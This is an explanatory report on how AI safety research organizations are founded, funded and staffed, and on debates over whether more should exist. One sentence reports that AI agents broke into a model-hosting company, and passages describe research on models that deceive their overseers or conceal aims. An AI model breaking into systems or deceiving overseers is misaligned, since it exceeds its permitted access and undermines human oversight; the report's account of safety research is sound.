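# How new AI safety research organizations are founded

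## What it takes to start a safety research organization

An AI safety research organization mainly studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some of its researchers may test models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving the people who oversee them (evaluations, or evals). Others examine the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability) or try to prove what a training method can guarantee. Some organizations work on law and policy. These organizations usually produce papers, software or reports on particular models. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Most of its peers are much smaller than Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan,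 2026).

AI companies, universities and individuals funded by grants also do this kind of research. These settings differ mainly in who decides what to work on and what resources researchers have when they start.

A safety team at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has the best access to the most capable current models, plenty of computing power, and high salaries. It is also a small part of a business that sells those models. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts the safety team at under 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and under 1% at one of them. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, works with these companies from outside and tells job applicants that it chooses its own agenda and what it publishes. The founders of Sequent, a large nonprofit announced in June 2026, considered joining a company and gave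 two reasons for staying out. If they find only obstacles to making AI safe, they want to be free to say so loudly, and they believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. They concede that a company would have solved several problems for them, including model access and security.

University groups start with a legal entity, a payroll and doctoral students, but their leaders also have teaching and departmental duties. Before co-founding Sequent, Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Independent researchers on grants have the least to set up, but Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, regards independent research as a temporary solution for a small group of people. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), he argues that almost nobody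 with a family or an established career will take the risk, and that many people work better in a team. These are his impressions, and he gives no data.

### The field since 2021

In 2021 perhaps two dozen groups did technical safety research. Donors linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX then became a major source of money, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. That month Ajeya Cotra began making technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. She wrote in a reply to Hobbhahn that she spent her first months on applicants affected by the collapse. Many new organizations still appeared from 2023, including Apollo and the interpretability group Timaeus, and from 2024 founders could apply to incubators devoted to safety. By 2026 the sums were much larger. Sequent set out to raise $100–150 million as a first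 step, and Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged shares worth $112 billion at the company's listing price to charitable causes of all kinds, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

In September 2025, about 70 organizations with some 600 full-time staff worked on technical safety, and about 45 with some 500 full-time staff worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The comparable staff total for 2022 was about 400. These unofficial figures rest on web searches and guesses at team sizes, and they omit many academic and Chinese groups. They also include company teams and university labs, so the number of independent organizations is well below the combined 115.

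### From idea to working organization

Founders need six things: a research agenda, one or more people committed to it, a legal structure, money, staff, and a result that outsiders can inspect. Each makes the next easier to get.

A new organization needs a **research agenda**, a connected set of research questions and methods that it commits to for a year or more. Apollo Research already had one when it announced itself in May 2023. The team wanted to detect models that look well behaved while concealing other aims. One group of researchers would break deception down into its component abilities and design tests for each. Another would work on detecting deception from a model's internals, which the team did not think was possible yet for the most advanced models. The team planned to combine the two approaches later.

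A research agenda normally rests on a theory of change, the stated steps by which the work is supposed to reduce risk from AI. Apollo's theory was that good tests would show companies and lawmakers when a model was deceptive, companies would then not release it, and researchers could try one remedy after another instead of having a single chance to get it right. This depends on companies granting access to their models, as Apollo acknowledged in its announcement.

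Hobbhahn thinks founders can start without a great agenda. They can replicate other people's experiments, extend an existing agenda, or ask established organizations for projects to take over, and their own ideas will come after a year or so. This seems reasonable for a small trial, though it leaves a funder with little to judge except the people.

A written agenda gives possible co-founders something to agree or disagree with. Hobbhahn's impression is that many people would quickly join a new organization if somebody else took charge, but few will commit to leading one. He recommends that two to five people work together for six months on independent funding and then either make the arrangement permanent or disband. Apollo started with an unusually large team, and its members expected this to go well because many of them had already worked together.

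People without a co-founder can look for one in an incubator, a programme that helps people start an organization, often before they have a settled idea. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes an incubator that begins with joint projects, in which participants find out how well they work together. An accelerator is a fixed-length programme for existing teams, usually with money, mentors and a final pitch to funders. In biotech, an investment firm often devises and tests company ideas itself and then recruits the leaders, a practice known as venture creation.

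Once a team forms, it needs a legal entity that can employ people and receive money. A nonprofit has no owners and must put any surplus back into its purpose. A for-profit company belongs to the people who hold its equity (shares in the company), and they may take profits from it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Nonprofits and for-profit companies both have a board, a group of people who have final legal responsibility for the organization and can usually appoint and dismiss its chief executive.

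Many founders put off choosing a legal form by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status of its own and usually handles its payroll and accounts. The practical reason, according to Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, is that some grantmakers will pay only public charities, and setting one up is slow and expensive. Ashgro has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells fiscal sponsorship. Apollo launched under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity, before deciding on its permanent form. Later in 2023, the team said in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* that it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year.

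Seed funding is the first outside money that lets founders work full time and hire. It can be an investment or a grant, which is money for a stated purpose that the recipient does not repay and that buys no ownership. Some seed funding comes from regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement from a budget that a donor or platform gives them. Founders of companies can also sell equity, often through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round.

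Apollo's figures give an idea of how much money a new safety research organization needed in 2023. At launch, the team had some starter funding and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. In June, Open Philanthropy granted it $1,535,480 for startup costs (*Apollo Research*, 2023). Apollo estimated that each researcher cost $150,000–250,000 a year, including a London salary, computing and overheads, so the grant would have paid for six to ten researchers for one year. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support.

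Founders track their runway, the number of months their organization can operate on the cash it has. In early 2024, Timaeus had enough cash to last until October, while paying salaries well below the usual rates in the field (Timaeus, 2024).

Funders scrutinize new organizations more closely than individuals. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy had a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's doctorate or career change. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications, particularly with younger founders. She was then the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, so a good proposal could be delayed for reasons unrelated to its quality.

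**First hires.** Once a new organization has funding, its research agenda determines whom it looks for. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that hiring across the field was extremely selective. New organizations have a particular reason to be selective because they have few people who can supervise beginners. Four months after its launch, Timaeus said its bottleneck was finding senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects.

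*Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts of a first hiring round, at Arcadia Impact, a London organization that built a new alignment team in 2026. Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal. Applicants had to identify a gap in current safety research, describe how they would approach it, and explain how they would get the findings to the people who need them. The graders did not see names. Draganov, who leads the team's research, thinks that this test and the applicants' references would have been enough to assess research ability, and that interviews mostly helped him judge whether a person would fit in. The team was only four months old when he wrote this, so it is still unknown whether the method picked the right people.

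**First public results.** Results let outsiders check whether the research agenda works, and founders use them when they next ask for money. Timaeus based its agenda on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how a model's complexity changes as it learns. Critics had fair reason to doubt that the theory applied to real neural networks. In its first progress report, the team said it could now accurately estimate the theory's central quantity in simplified networks of up to 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It had also used the theory to find distinct stages in the training of a small language model with 3 million parameters. These models were very small by 2024 standards, and the team presented the results as support for the agenda's premises, with useful safety tools still to come. In the same report, the team asked for funding, computing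 power and senior staff.

Organizations often take these steps in a different order. By the time Timaeus announced itself in late October 2023, its researchers and their collaborators had finished, or nearly finished, two of the four papers in that report, and had held a four-day workshop and a hackathon.

Arcadia secured funding for its team before looking for researchers. It was already a legal entity when it applied for a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and promised to recruit researchers if it won. After the institute approved the grant, Arcadia hired seven at once. Draganov and Robertson call this highly unusual. It worked because Arcadia had collaborated with the institute before, a history that a group of strangers with a good idea would not have had.

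Sequent is partly a spin-out, a new organization formed when an existing team or project leaves its institution. Its founders come from Timaeus and the institute's alignment team, so they brought agendas, colleagues and published work with them. They still needed mostly money and more people, and they aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

So the order is best read as a list of dependencies. A team can wait a year to set up its permanent legal entity if a sponsor provides a legal home in the meantime, and it can develop a distinctive agenda later if a funder trusts the people involved. It is much harder to start without someone who will commit, or without earlier work that gives strangers a reason to trust the team.

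### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything known about founding these organizations comes from people who founded one or who help others do it. Many of the documents also had a practical purpose. For example, Apollo's announcement asked for donations, and Timaeus's report was partly an appeal for money and staff. Hobbhahn says his essay is biased because he had just started an organization. Robertson disclosed that she had worked part time at Coefficient Giving and was about to join full time. The accounts may still be accurate, but few outsiders have checked them. Grant amounts are the most reliable figures because the funder publishes them separately from the recipient. Claims about team culture, the quality of hires or the usefulness of a programme usually come from only one of the parties involved.

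Published accounts also over-represent organizations that survived. Founders whose organizations still exist have a reason to write about how they began, while people who gave up after six months mostly take another job. If ten teams started without an agenda and the two that survived recommended it, readers would hear mainly from those two.

An organization's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is hard to measure. Its researchers might otherwise have done similar work at a company or university, or left the field. No controlled study compares founders who received a grant or an incubator place with similar people who did not. Funders and incubators pick the applicants they think most likely to succeed, so a high success rate may be due to the help founders received, good selection, or both.

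## Whether to found a new organization or join an existing one

People who could start a safety organization usually have other options, and starting one means giving up that other work. In September 2023, a few months after Apollo Research launched, Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field should accept this trade-off more often. He thinks that under normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing organization, learn from its senior people and help it grow from within, and that people who already work at a safety organization should stay there in nearly all cases. But he considered the circumstances of 2023 far from normal, for three reasons.

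### Hobbhahn's three premises

His first premise is that many people whom safety organizations reject could do useful work. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could probably have staffed a handful of new organizations. His best guess was that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places. The low figure roughly counts people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the high figure includes those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He says he had no solid method and based the range on his impressions of hiring rounds and training programmes. He kept the underlying numbers private.

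One counterargument is that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress, and they find jobs anyway. Hobbhahn replies that nobody can reliably identify them in advance, and that the same reasoning would justify capping the field at any size, whether 500 people or 10,000. This is a good argument against a fixed cap, but it doesn't show that the typical rejected applicant is worth a senior researcher's time.

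Hobbhahn also argued that existing organizations hire too slowly. He assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full time on alignment, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo moon programme. To get near those numbers in time, he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He thought a handful of existing organizations could grow tenfold in about four years, but probably not in two. He called this part of his argument speculative. The comparison is also loose, since most people on the Manhattan Project built or ran plants.

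He was right that growth would fall short of his target. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field had about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and only doubled by 2025. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about ten years. The doubling includes staff at newly founded organizations, so founding on the scale of 2023–2025 was not enough to reach his target either.

The third premise is that failed attempts do little harm. Hobbhahn thinks this could hold even if more than half of new organizations failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety, and some might have joined teams that make AI more capable. After a failure, they could take their new skills to another safety organization. This premise is the strongest reason to found an organization, and whether it holds depends heavily on who the founder and first hires are.

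### Whether founders would do more good as managers

In the comments on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ben West objected that most people who could found an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one. His intuition was that they would have more impact there.

Hobbhahn replied that this depends on how many people they would get to manage, since existing organizations were hiring slowly. It also depends on their agenda, because if no existing organization works on anything similar, they would have to found one to use their management skills on it. The last factor is how large the field needs to be. If 100 to 500 people are enough, West's path is probably better.

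West questioned the point about slow hiring. The standard assumption is that large and small companies grow by similar percentages, so the large ones add more people. A 200-person organization that grows by 10% adds 20 staff, while a five-person team would have to grow to five times its size to add as many.

Magdalena Wache, another commenter, gave reasons why safety organizations may not follow this pattern. She used to think expanding existing organizations was better, because they already had managers and operations staff. After talking to a few people who worked at them, she concluded that expansion is much harder than it looks. Larger organizations are harder to manage, they change direction more slowly, and growth does not necessarily save much on administration. Their projects also share a reputation, so one team's mistake can hurt the others.

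Later evidence supports her. Many of the people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 worked at organizations that lacked senior staff to supervise newcomers. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell. Some larger organizations had room for more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring.

However, the same shortage strengthens West's objection. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research management a substantial bottleneck, and the hiring managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who can lead work independently. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, adds that a good head of operations might let an organization hire several more researchers. Good founders need many of the same skills. When someone with these skills founds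 a new organization, an existing one may miss out on several hires that person would have made possible.

Some people have fewer options for joining an existing organization. A commenter pointed out that many live in places with no safety organization and cannot or will not move. Zurek notes that government posts may also require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Agendas, mentors and money

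Another objection is that the field is short of good agendas and mentors, and new organizations supply neither. Hobbhahn agrees that mentoring is a huge bottleneck, but thinks people can learn to lead research by doing it. He knew many people without experience leading research whom he would trust with an agenda for three to ten researchers. Many of the best mentors had well-paid jobs at AI companies, where they had little reason to take on lots of newcomers. New organizations would let other people learn to mentor.

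This seems plausible over several years, but in the short run founding an organization does not add senior researchers to the field. If an experienced supervisor leaves a team to start an organization, the old team loses that person's supervision, and the founder now spends part of the week raising money. Total supervision in the field rises only if the founder was supervising few people before.

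Some people also worried that new organizations would draw strong researchers away from AI companies' safety teams. Hobbhahn found this unconvincing because the companies offer more money, computing power, status and mentoring, and could probably hire these people if they wanted them. He is right that the companies can compete, but a researcher who chooses a new organization over a company might still have done more useful work at the company.

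Hobbhahn also guessed that funders would support new organizations that met their standards, and he proposed a standard starter grant for small teams. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was more cautious. She replied that she would be excited to fund many projects, including some new safety organizations, but that readers who tried to start one might not find it easy to raise money from her. She had held off on an open call for technical proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. Open Philanthropy also had no settled policy on new research organizations, so she had to think through each case from scratch.

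Other funders could not easily solve this problem. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, expected the fund to prioritize independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations even if its donations doubled. Thomas Kwa commented that two established safety nonprofits had stopped or nearly stopped hiring for lack of money, though he later became less sure that funding was the bottleneck. If his first view was right, lack of money was part of the reason existing organizations weren't growing, and a new organization would have competed with them for the same grants.

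### The premises in 2026

Many more people want to enter the field than before. MATS published its selection figures for summer 2026 in *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The last column below divides each number by the 126 offers.

| Stage reached | People | People per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 15.8 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 6.4 |
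| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 4.1 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 1.5 |
| Offered a place | 126 | 1.0 |

The table covers most of Hobbhahn's range of 2 to 20, depending on which row we count as the capable people. The top row is clearly too generous. The 189 ranked applicants may be too few, since mentors have little reason to rank many more people than they can take. Four capable people per offer seems reasonable, although these people applied for a training place, and a job usually demands more.

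Zurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the field's staff in September 2025. Many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, according to research she had not yet published. She also found that many admit fewer people than they have room for, so some selectors evidently do not see a large surplus of suitable applicants.

The figures for jobs are similarly hard to interpret. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports from interviews that one organization received 670 applications for a single post, and that a hiring manager routinely found at least 20 apparently qualified candidates per round. Yet positions stay open for months, partly because some organizations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One organization found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

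Few safety jobs are open to junior people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised jobs at eight safety organizations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The early-career share at Anthropic was similar, though most of its openings were not safety jobs. MATS Research also learned from its interviews that AI companies use their existing engineers to fill many of the jobs that put safety methods into products.

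In 2023, Hobbhahn wanted at least half of MATS participants to find work immediately after the programme, and thought the field was not close. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security. This figure isn't directly comparable to his target, because it comes from the programme itself and includes people who took a year or more to find a job. It still suggests that many of the people he worried about eventually found jobs in the field.

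So the claim about unused talent is strongest for people who need supervision, which is what organizations are least able to provide. The claim may also become less relevant. Organizations told MATS Research that they expect to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI systems do more of the routine work.

Experienced people probably give up more pay to found an organization than they used to. Bennett (2026) reports in *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* pay of $266,000–$555,000 plus equity for OpenAI engineers who work on preventing misuse. He writes for a job board, so this is weak evidence about safety salaries in general. Still, even the bottom of that range is more than Apollo's whole budget per researcher in 2023. High pay elsewhere also makes first hires harder to attract, though it is a poor measure of how much a job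 reduces risk.

### Kidd's call for founders and Mehta's doubts

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, wants many more people to found organizations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025, he reports that applications for MATS fellowships grow by a factor of 1.8 each year, but the number of researchers deployed grows by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate, the number of researchers would grow about sixfold in eight years, while Kidd has in mind a field 10 to 100 times as large by then. He believes founders can help because each one recruits and trains many others.

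Kidd disagrees that the field lacks ideas and lists several agendas that he thinks could absorb more people. He is also not worried about diluting the field's quality, because grantmakers and later-stage programmes can keep their standards high. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder himself, he has a conflict of interest.

Ronak Mehta was much more pessimistic in May 2026, while winding down a company that built tools for automated safety research. He thought AI companies would build most such tools anyway, faster than an outsider could, and that nonprofits mostly had to convince one large funder. He also suspected that small grants can do more harm than good by keeping founders going without paying for the work they set out to do. He estimated that the three jobs he was doing would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates.

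Kidd and Mehta disagree less than they seem to. Kidd is talking about what the whole field needs, while Mehta is talking about what a small, underfunded team can achieve in an area where AI companies are active. The field could need 50 more organizations even if most people who consider starting one should take a job instead. The large sums that donors may give after Anthropic's listing would help with Mehta's funding problem but would not stop AI companies from building the same tools.

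Neither of them shows that founders are the scarcest resource. Zurek looked for solid evidence of a founder shortage and found none. She guesses that people start at most a few dozen safety organizations a year, and that perhaps only a few have a real impact.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows which of these disagreements matter most. Its unit is the researcher-year, the work a typical researcher at an established safety organization does in a year.

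Suppose one founder and four first hires spend two years on a new organization. It has a 20% chance of success, which is generous if Zurek's guess is right. If it succeeds, it employs ten researchers for five years. That is 50 researcher-years, or 40 after subtracting 10 for what these people would have done elsewhere. If it fails, the papers and experience it leaves behind are worth 3 researcher-years.

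The founder would otherwise have been a good manager at an existing organization, worth 3 researcher-years per year, or 6 in total. The four hires would have had ordinary safety jobs, worth 8 in total. The net value is then:

(chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of a failed attempt) − value of the alternatives

= (0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 3) − 14 = −3.6

On these numbers, the founder should take the management job. But if the four hires would otherwise have worked outside AI safety, the alternatives are worth only 6 and the result is +4.4. The table shows the result in both cases when one other input changes.

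| Change | Hires would have had safety jobs | Hires would have worked outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| Chance of success 10% | −7.3 | +0.7 |
| Chance of success 40% | +3.8 | +11.8 |
| Value of success 20 | −7.6 | +0.4 |
| Value of success 80 | +4.4 | +12.4 |
| Value of a failed attempt 0 | −6.0 | +2.0 |
| Value of a failed attempt 6 | −1.2 | +6.8 |

The value of founding a new organization depends heavily on what its hires would otherwise have done. If they would have had safety jobs anyway, the organization needs about a 30% chance of success to break even, compared with only about 8% if they would not. The value of a failed attempt matters much less. People do learn from failure, as Hobbhahn points out, but this does not change whether the expected value is positive or negative in either case. A failure that does active harm, for example by speeding up dangerous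 AI development, could change that.

The calculation leaves out what else the grant could have funded. If the hires come from outside the field, but the funder could have used the same grant to add just five researcher-years at an existing organization, the +4.4 becomes −0.6. The result therefore depends on whether existing organizations can expand, since they might have both employed the founder and used the grant. The MATS Research interviews suggest that many cannot expand quickly, which is the best current argument for founding a new organization.

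What people give up to join a new organization is related to its chance of success. Applicants whom every existing organization has rejected give up little by joining, but a team made up only of them is probably less likely to succeed. The case for founding is strongest when an experienced founder can train people the field would otherwise lose.

### When each choice is better

Joining an existing organization is better for most people who have a good offer, especially if they have never supervised research or if the employer would let them pursue the agenda they care about. It is also better for a strong manager whose likely first hires already work in AI safety, unless those hires would do much better work at the new organization. Someone who wants to build a tool that AI companies will probably release within a year should usually join one of those companies or choose another project.

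Founding a new organization makes more sense when no existing one will take on the research agenda and the founder can supervise the first hires without relying on mentors who are already busy. The case is stronger if those hires would otherwise leave the field, and if the new organization has enough money to produce a result that outsiders can judge.

Many people won't know which of these descriptions fits them. For them, the six-month trial that Hobbhahn recommends is sensible, because a team that stops after six months gives up only a quarter as much other work as one that stops after two years.

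## Why capable founders are scarce

The founder of a safety research organization has four jobs, and each needs a different ability. The first is choosing research problems. This takes what MATS Research calls research taste, which means seeing which directions are promising, planning projects of a sensible size, and setting priorities without constant guidance. The second is managing researchers, which includes hiring them, giving them feedback, and noticing early when a project is stuck. The other two are raising money and running operations such as payroll, contracts, and accounts.

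Suppose one in five good researchers is also a good manager, one in five is good at raising money, and one in five can run operations. If these abilities were unrelated, only one good researcher in 125 would have all three. The numbers are illustrative, and some of the abilities are probably correlated. For example, people who explain ideas clearly are likely to be better at both managing and fundraising.

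Other abilities that founders need may tend not to occur together. In 2024, several people at growing organizations told MATS Research that strong research vision seemed to go with less willingness to compromise. This pattern could partly result from how organizations hire. They hire people who are excellent researchers or excellent colleagues and turn away people who are neither, so the two qualities would look opposed among the people they work with, even if they were unrelated in general.

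A research career mainly trains the first ability. Doctoral students spend years on experiments and papers, usually managing nobody and relying on a supervisor to bring in the money. Ryan Kidd, who has a doctorate in physics, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that running MATS was his first professional experience of managing people, though he had practised in the scouts and a student group. Professors do learn to supervise people and apply for grants, but few leave tenured posts to start something new, as Daniel Murfet did before co-founding Sequent.

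Researchers also have a clearer route to funding than founders do. Kidd told Haimes that a researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from a leading figure, whereas it isn't at all clear what a would-be founder should do to convince funders.

The field's youth makes the shortage worse. Its technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of its 2025 staff had probably been there for three years or less. Few people have had time to learn all four jobs inside the field.

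### What safety teams told MATS Research

The best evidence on which abilities are missing comes from 31 anonymous interviews that MATS Research held in the winter and spring of 2024 with people including senior researchers, leaders of organizations, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. MATS published its own summary of what the interviewees agreed on, so outsiders can't check how many people held each view.

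MATS sorted researchers and the people around them into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to contribute to it, but are best at managing people and projects or communicating the work. MATS stressed that these are loose categories and that experienced people often fit more than one.

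The types in demand depended on the size of the organization:

| Where | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organizations begin with one connector's idea, so they rarely want a second connector. They also tend to be short of money, and the founders usually have enough people skills to manage a handful of staff. Organizations strongly need research managers once they have about 20 staff. In the comments, one of the people who wrote up the interviews estimated that a manager lets an organization employ 5 to 10 more iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces. That would make one manager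 worth 2.5 to 5 employees, provided the organization can find the extra people and could not have hired them without the manager.

MATS had started the project to check a common claim that the field mostly lacks research leaders. It found the claim somewhat true, mainly for mid-sized organizations, but even there people skills often mattered more than new insights. Several organizations looking for a manager with strong research taste decided that the manager had to be able to work with others but didn't need the research taste, because their existing leaders already had it.

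These interviews show a shortage of managers, which isn't quite the same as a shortage of founders. MATS asked existing organizations whom they wanted to hire, which one commenter compared to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founding. Still, managers and founders need some of the same skills, so the two shortages are probably related.

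The interviews also suggest that the missing skills are common outside the field. Organizations often hired amplifiers who had little previous contact with AI safety, although connectors were nearly impossible to find elsewhere. But too few experienced managers were moving into the field, and too few researchers into management.

When MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025, demand for amplifiers was still growing, but most of the technical organizations now expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experimental work. If they are right, founders with original agendas will matter more, and they may have fewer junior staff to manage. Nobody has formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, and that year's interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later.

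### Kidd's explanation

Kidd thinks the field discourages people from becoming founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that researchers tend to get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founders. An ambitious person who responds to these incentives will choose research. He points out that many successful founders, including Shlegeris and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, have research-heavy roles, and he suspects that the field admires them for their research.

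He also thinks that the people most worried about an AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and interested in theory. He argues that this temperament puts them off business risk, whereas founders have to court investors and release unfinished products. If he is right, the field starts with fewer potential founders than an ordinary technology sector of the same size.

Kidd admits that his evidence is thin, but some of what he later told Haimes supports the point about status. When members of his operations team visited an AI safety office, people looked disappointed to hear what they did. But Kidd conceded that any stigma had not visibly reduced the number of applicants for operations jobs at MATS, which hires only 2–3% of them. He thinks the real gap is in jobs between operations and research. The nearest equivalent in a technology company is a technical program manager, who coordinates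 engineers and understands their work without doing much of it.

The point about temperament has no data behind it, and it treats two kinds of risk as one. Founders risk their own income and reputation, and they also risk doing harm, for example by helping AI companies build more dangerous systems. The field probably loses some good founders because they fear for their income or reputation. Caution about doing harm is desirable, because a safety organization can do more harm than good.

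Kidd also reports that applications from would-be MATS mentors grow by a factor of 2.2 each year. The table below compares all three of his growth rates with the growth he wants. To reach the lower end of his target, tenfold growth in eight years, the field would have to grow by a factor of about 1.33 each year (the eighth root of 10).

| | Yearly factor | After eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor applications | 2.2 | × 550 |
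| Fellow applications | 1.8 | × 110 |
| Researchers deployed | 1.25 | × 6 |
| Rate needed for tenfold growth | 1.33 | × 10 |
| Rate needed for hundredfold growth | 1.78 | × 100 |

The annual growth factor of 1.25 is believable, because the estimated doubling of technical staff between 2022 and 2025 works out at 1.26 a year. It is also fairly close to Kidd's lower target. At 1.25, a programme that places 100 researchers this year would place 125 next year, while the lower target would require 133. The hundredfold target is far more demanding and would require 178.

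The two application rates are weaker evidence. An early copy of *AI safety undervalues founders* gave the mentor rate as 1.5 instead of 2.2, so that figure is best treated as rough. Applications also measure interest rather than need, and nobody expects the field to need 550 times as many mentors. Most importantly, Kidd blames the gap between applications and places on a lack of founders and training programmes, but a lack of senior staff or of jobs at existing organizations would produce the same gap.

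His figures on rejected mentors are more informative. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for its summer 2022 programme, but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd told Haimes that at least 100 of the mentors he turns away, and perhaps 150, are above his standard. If that is accurate, quite a few people can choose a research problem and supervise somebody on it for three months. But MATS finds, pays and houses the fellows they supervise. A founder has to do all of that alone, and then keep the staff for years. Founders may therefore be scarce because few people are able or willing to do this work on top of the research.

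### Whether good ideas are scarcer

Some critics disagree with Kidd about the bottleneck and think the field is short of good ideas and of people who can recognize them. The fullest version of this argument came from a commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* who hires for Lightcone, a nonprofit that supports the field. The commenter argued that an ordinary startup with a bad idea finds out when customers don't buy its product, while a safety nonprofit depends on funders, who may not notice for years that its work is useless. Its leaders therefore need to understand the problem in detail themselves to see when they have gone wrong. The commenter wanted more organizations, but only from people who had shown this judgement, preferably by publishing their thinking.

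The commenter also expected that many young people who take the general advice to start something would end up building AI training tasks to sell to AI companies. He guessed, without confidence, that this would make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The commenter answered that selling training tasks had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within one or two years.

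Another critic thought that multiplier effects, the main benefit Kidd claims for founders, are easy to overestimate. A founder may recruit 20 people to work on an important problem, but they may then drift towards an easier one that doesn't matter.

Kidd thinks the existing agendas could absorb many more people. He replies that if ideas really were the bottleneck, the answer would be to fund more attempts, with prizes for new ideas and programmes for developing agendas. He told Haimes that research group leaders and the people he considers exemplary connectors say they have more ideas than they can carry out. He asks people who tell him that all the current ideas are hopeless how they would recognize a good one.

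The testimony of research leaders is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who already leads an agenda will naturally want more people to work on it, which is no reassurance to someone who thinks the agenda is mistaken. Kidd's question to the sceptics is fair, but it also applies to him, because somebody has to decide which of the many ideas deserve an organization. When MATS Research asked an interviewee in 2024 whether another "big ideas" person would help, the interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people with ideas didn't have good ones.

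The two sides disagree less about research organizations than the argument suggests. Kidd agrees that the founders of these organizations should often be leading research papers. He mainly wants to encourage people without a research background to start training programmes, advocacy groups or companies. A research organization still needs somebody with excellent judgement about research and someone to do the other three jobs, but these can be different people.

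MATS has begun to train people for the second role through its *Founding & Field-Building* track, which is based on the view that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" who could champion them. The track's first fellows started on MATS's autumn programme on 28 September 2026, so it has no results yet.

### Ways to divide the work

**A researcher and an operator can start together.** Oliver Zhang co-founded MATS, then left to found the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks, and was still its chief operating officer when Kidd spoke to Haimes. Such a pair gives the organization both research and operational skills, but the organization then depends on the two continuing to agree. Ronak Mehta's company, for example, went through two co-founder splits.

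**Researchers can start alone and hire an operator early.** Apollo Research did roughly this. Its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, joined shortly after it began, and Kidd describes him as highly experienced. A hired executive is easier to replace than a co-founder, but costs a full salary when the team may have only four or five researchers. The MATS interviews suggest that most organizations don't need a full-time manager until they are several times that size. Operations work starts earlier, because even a team of three needs contracts and payroll. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* lists hiring order and neglected basics among the common mistakes of the first year. It was written by a practitioner who has 12 years' experience at young nonprofits in other sectors but is new to AI safety and asks readers for corrections.

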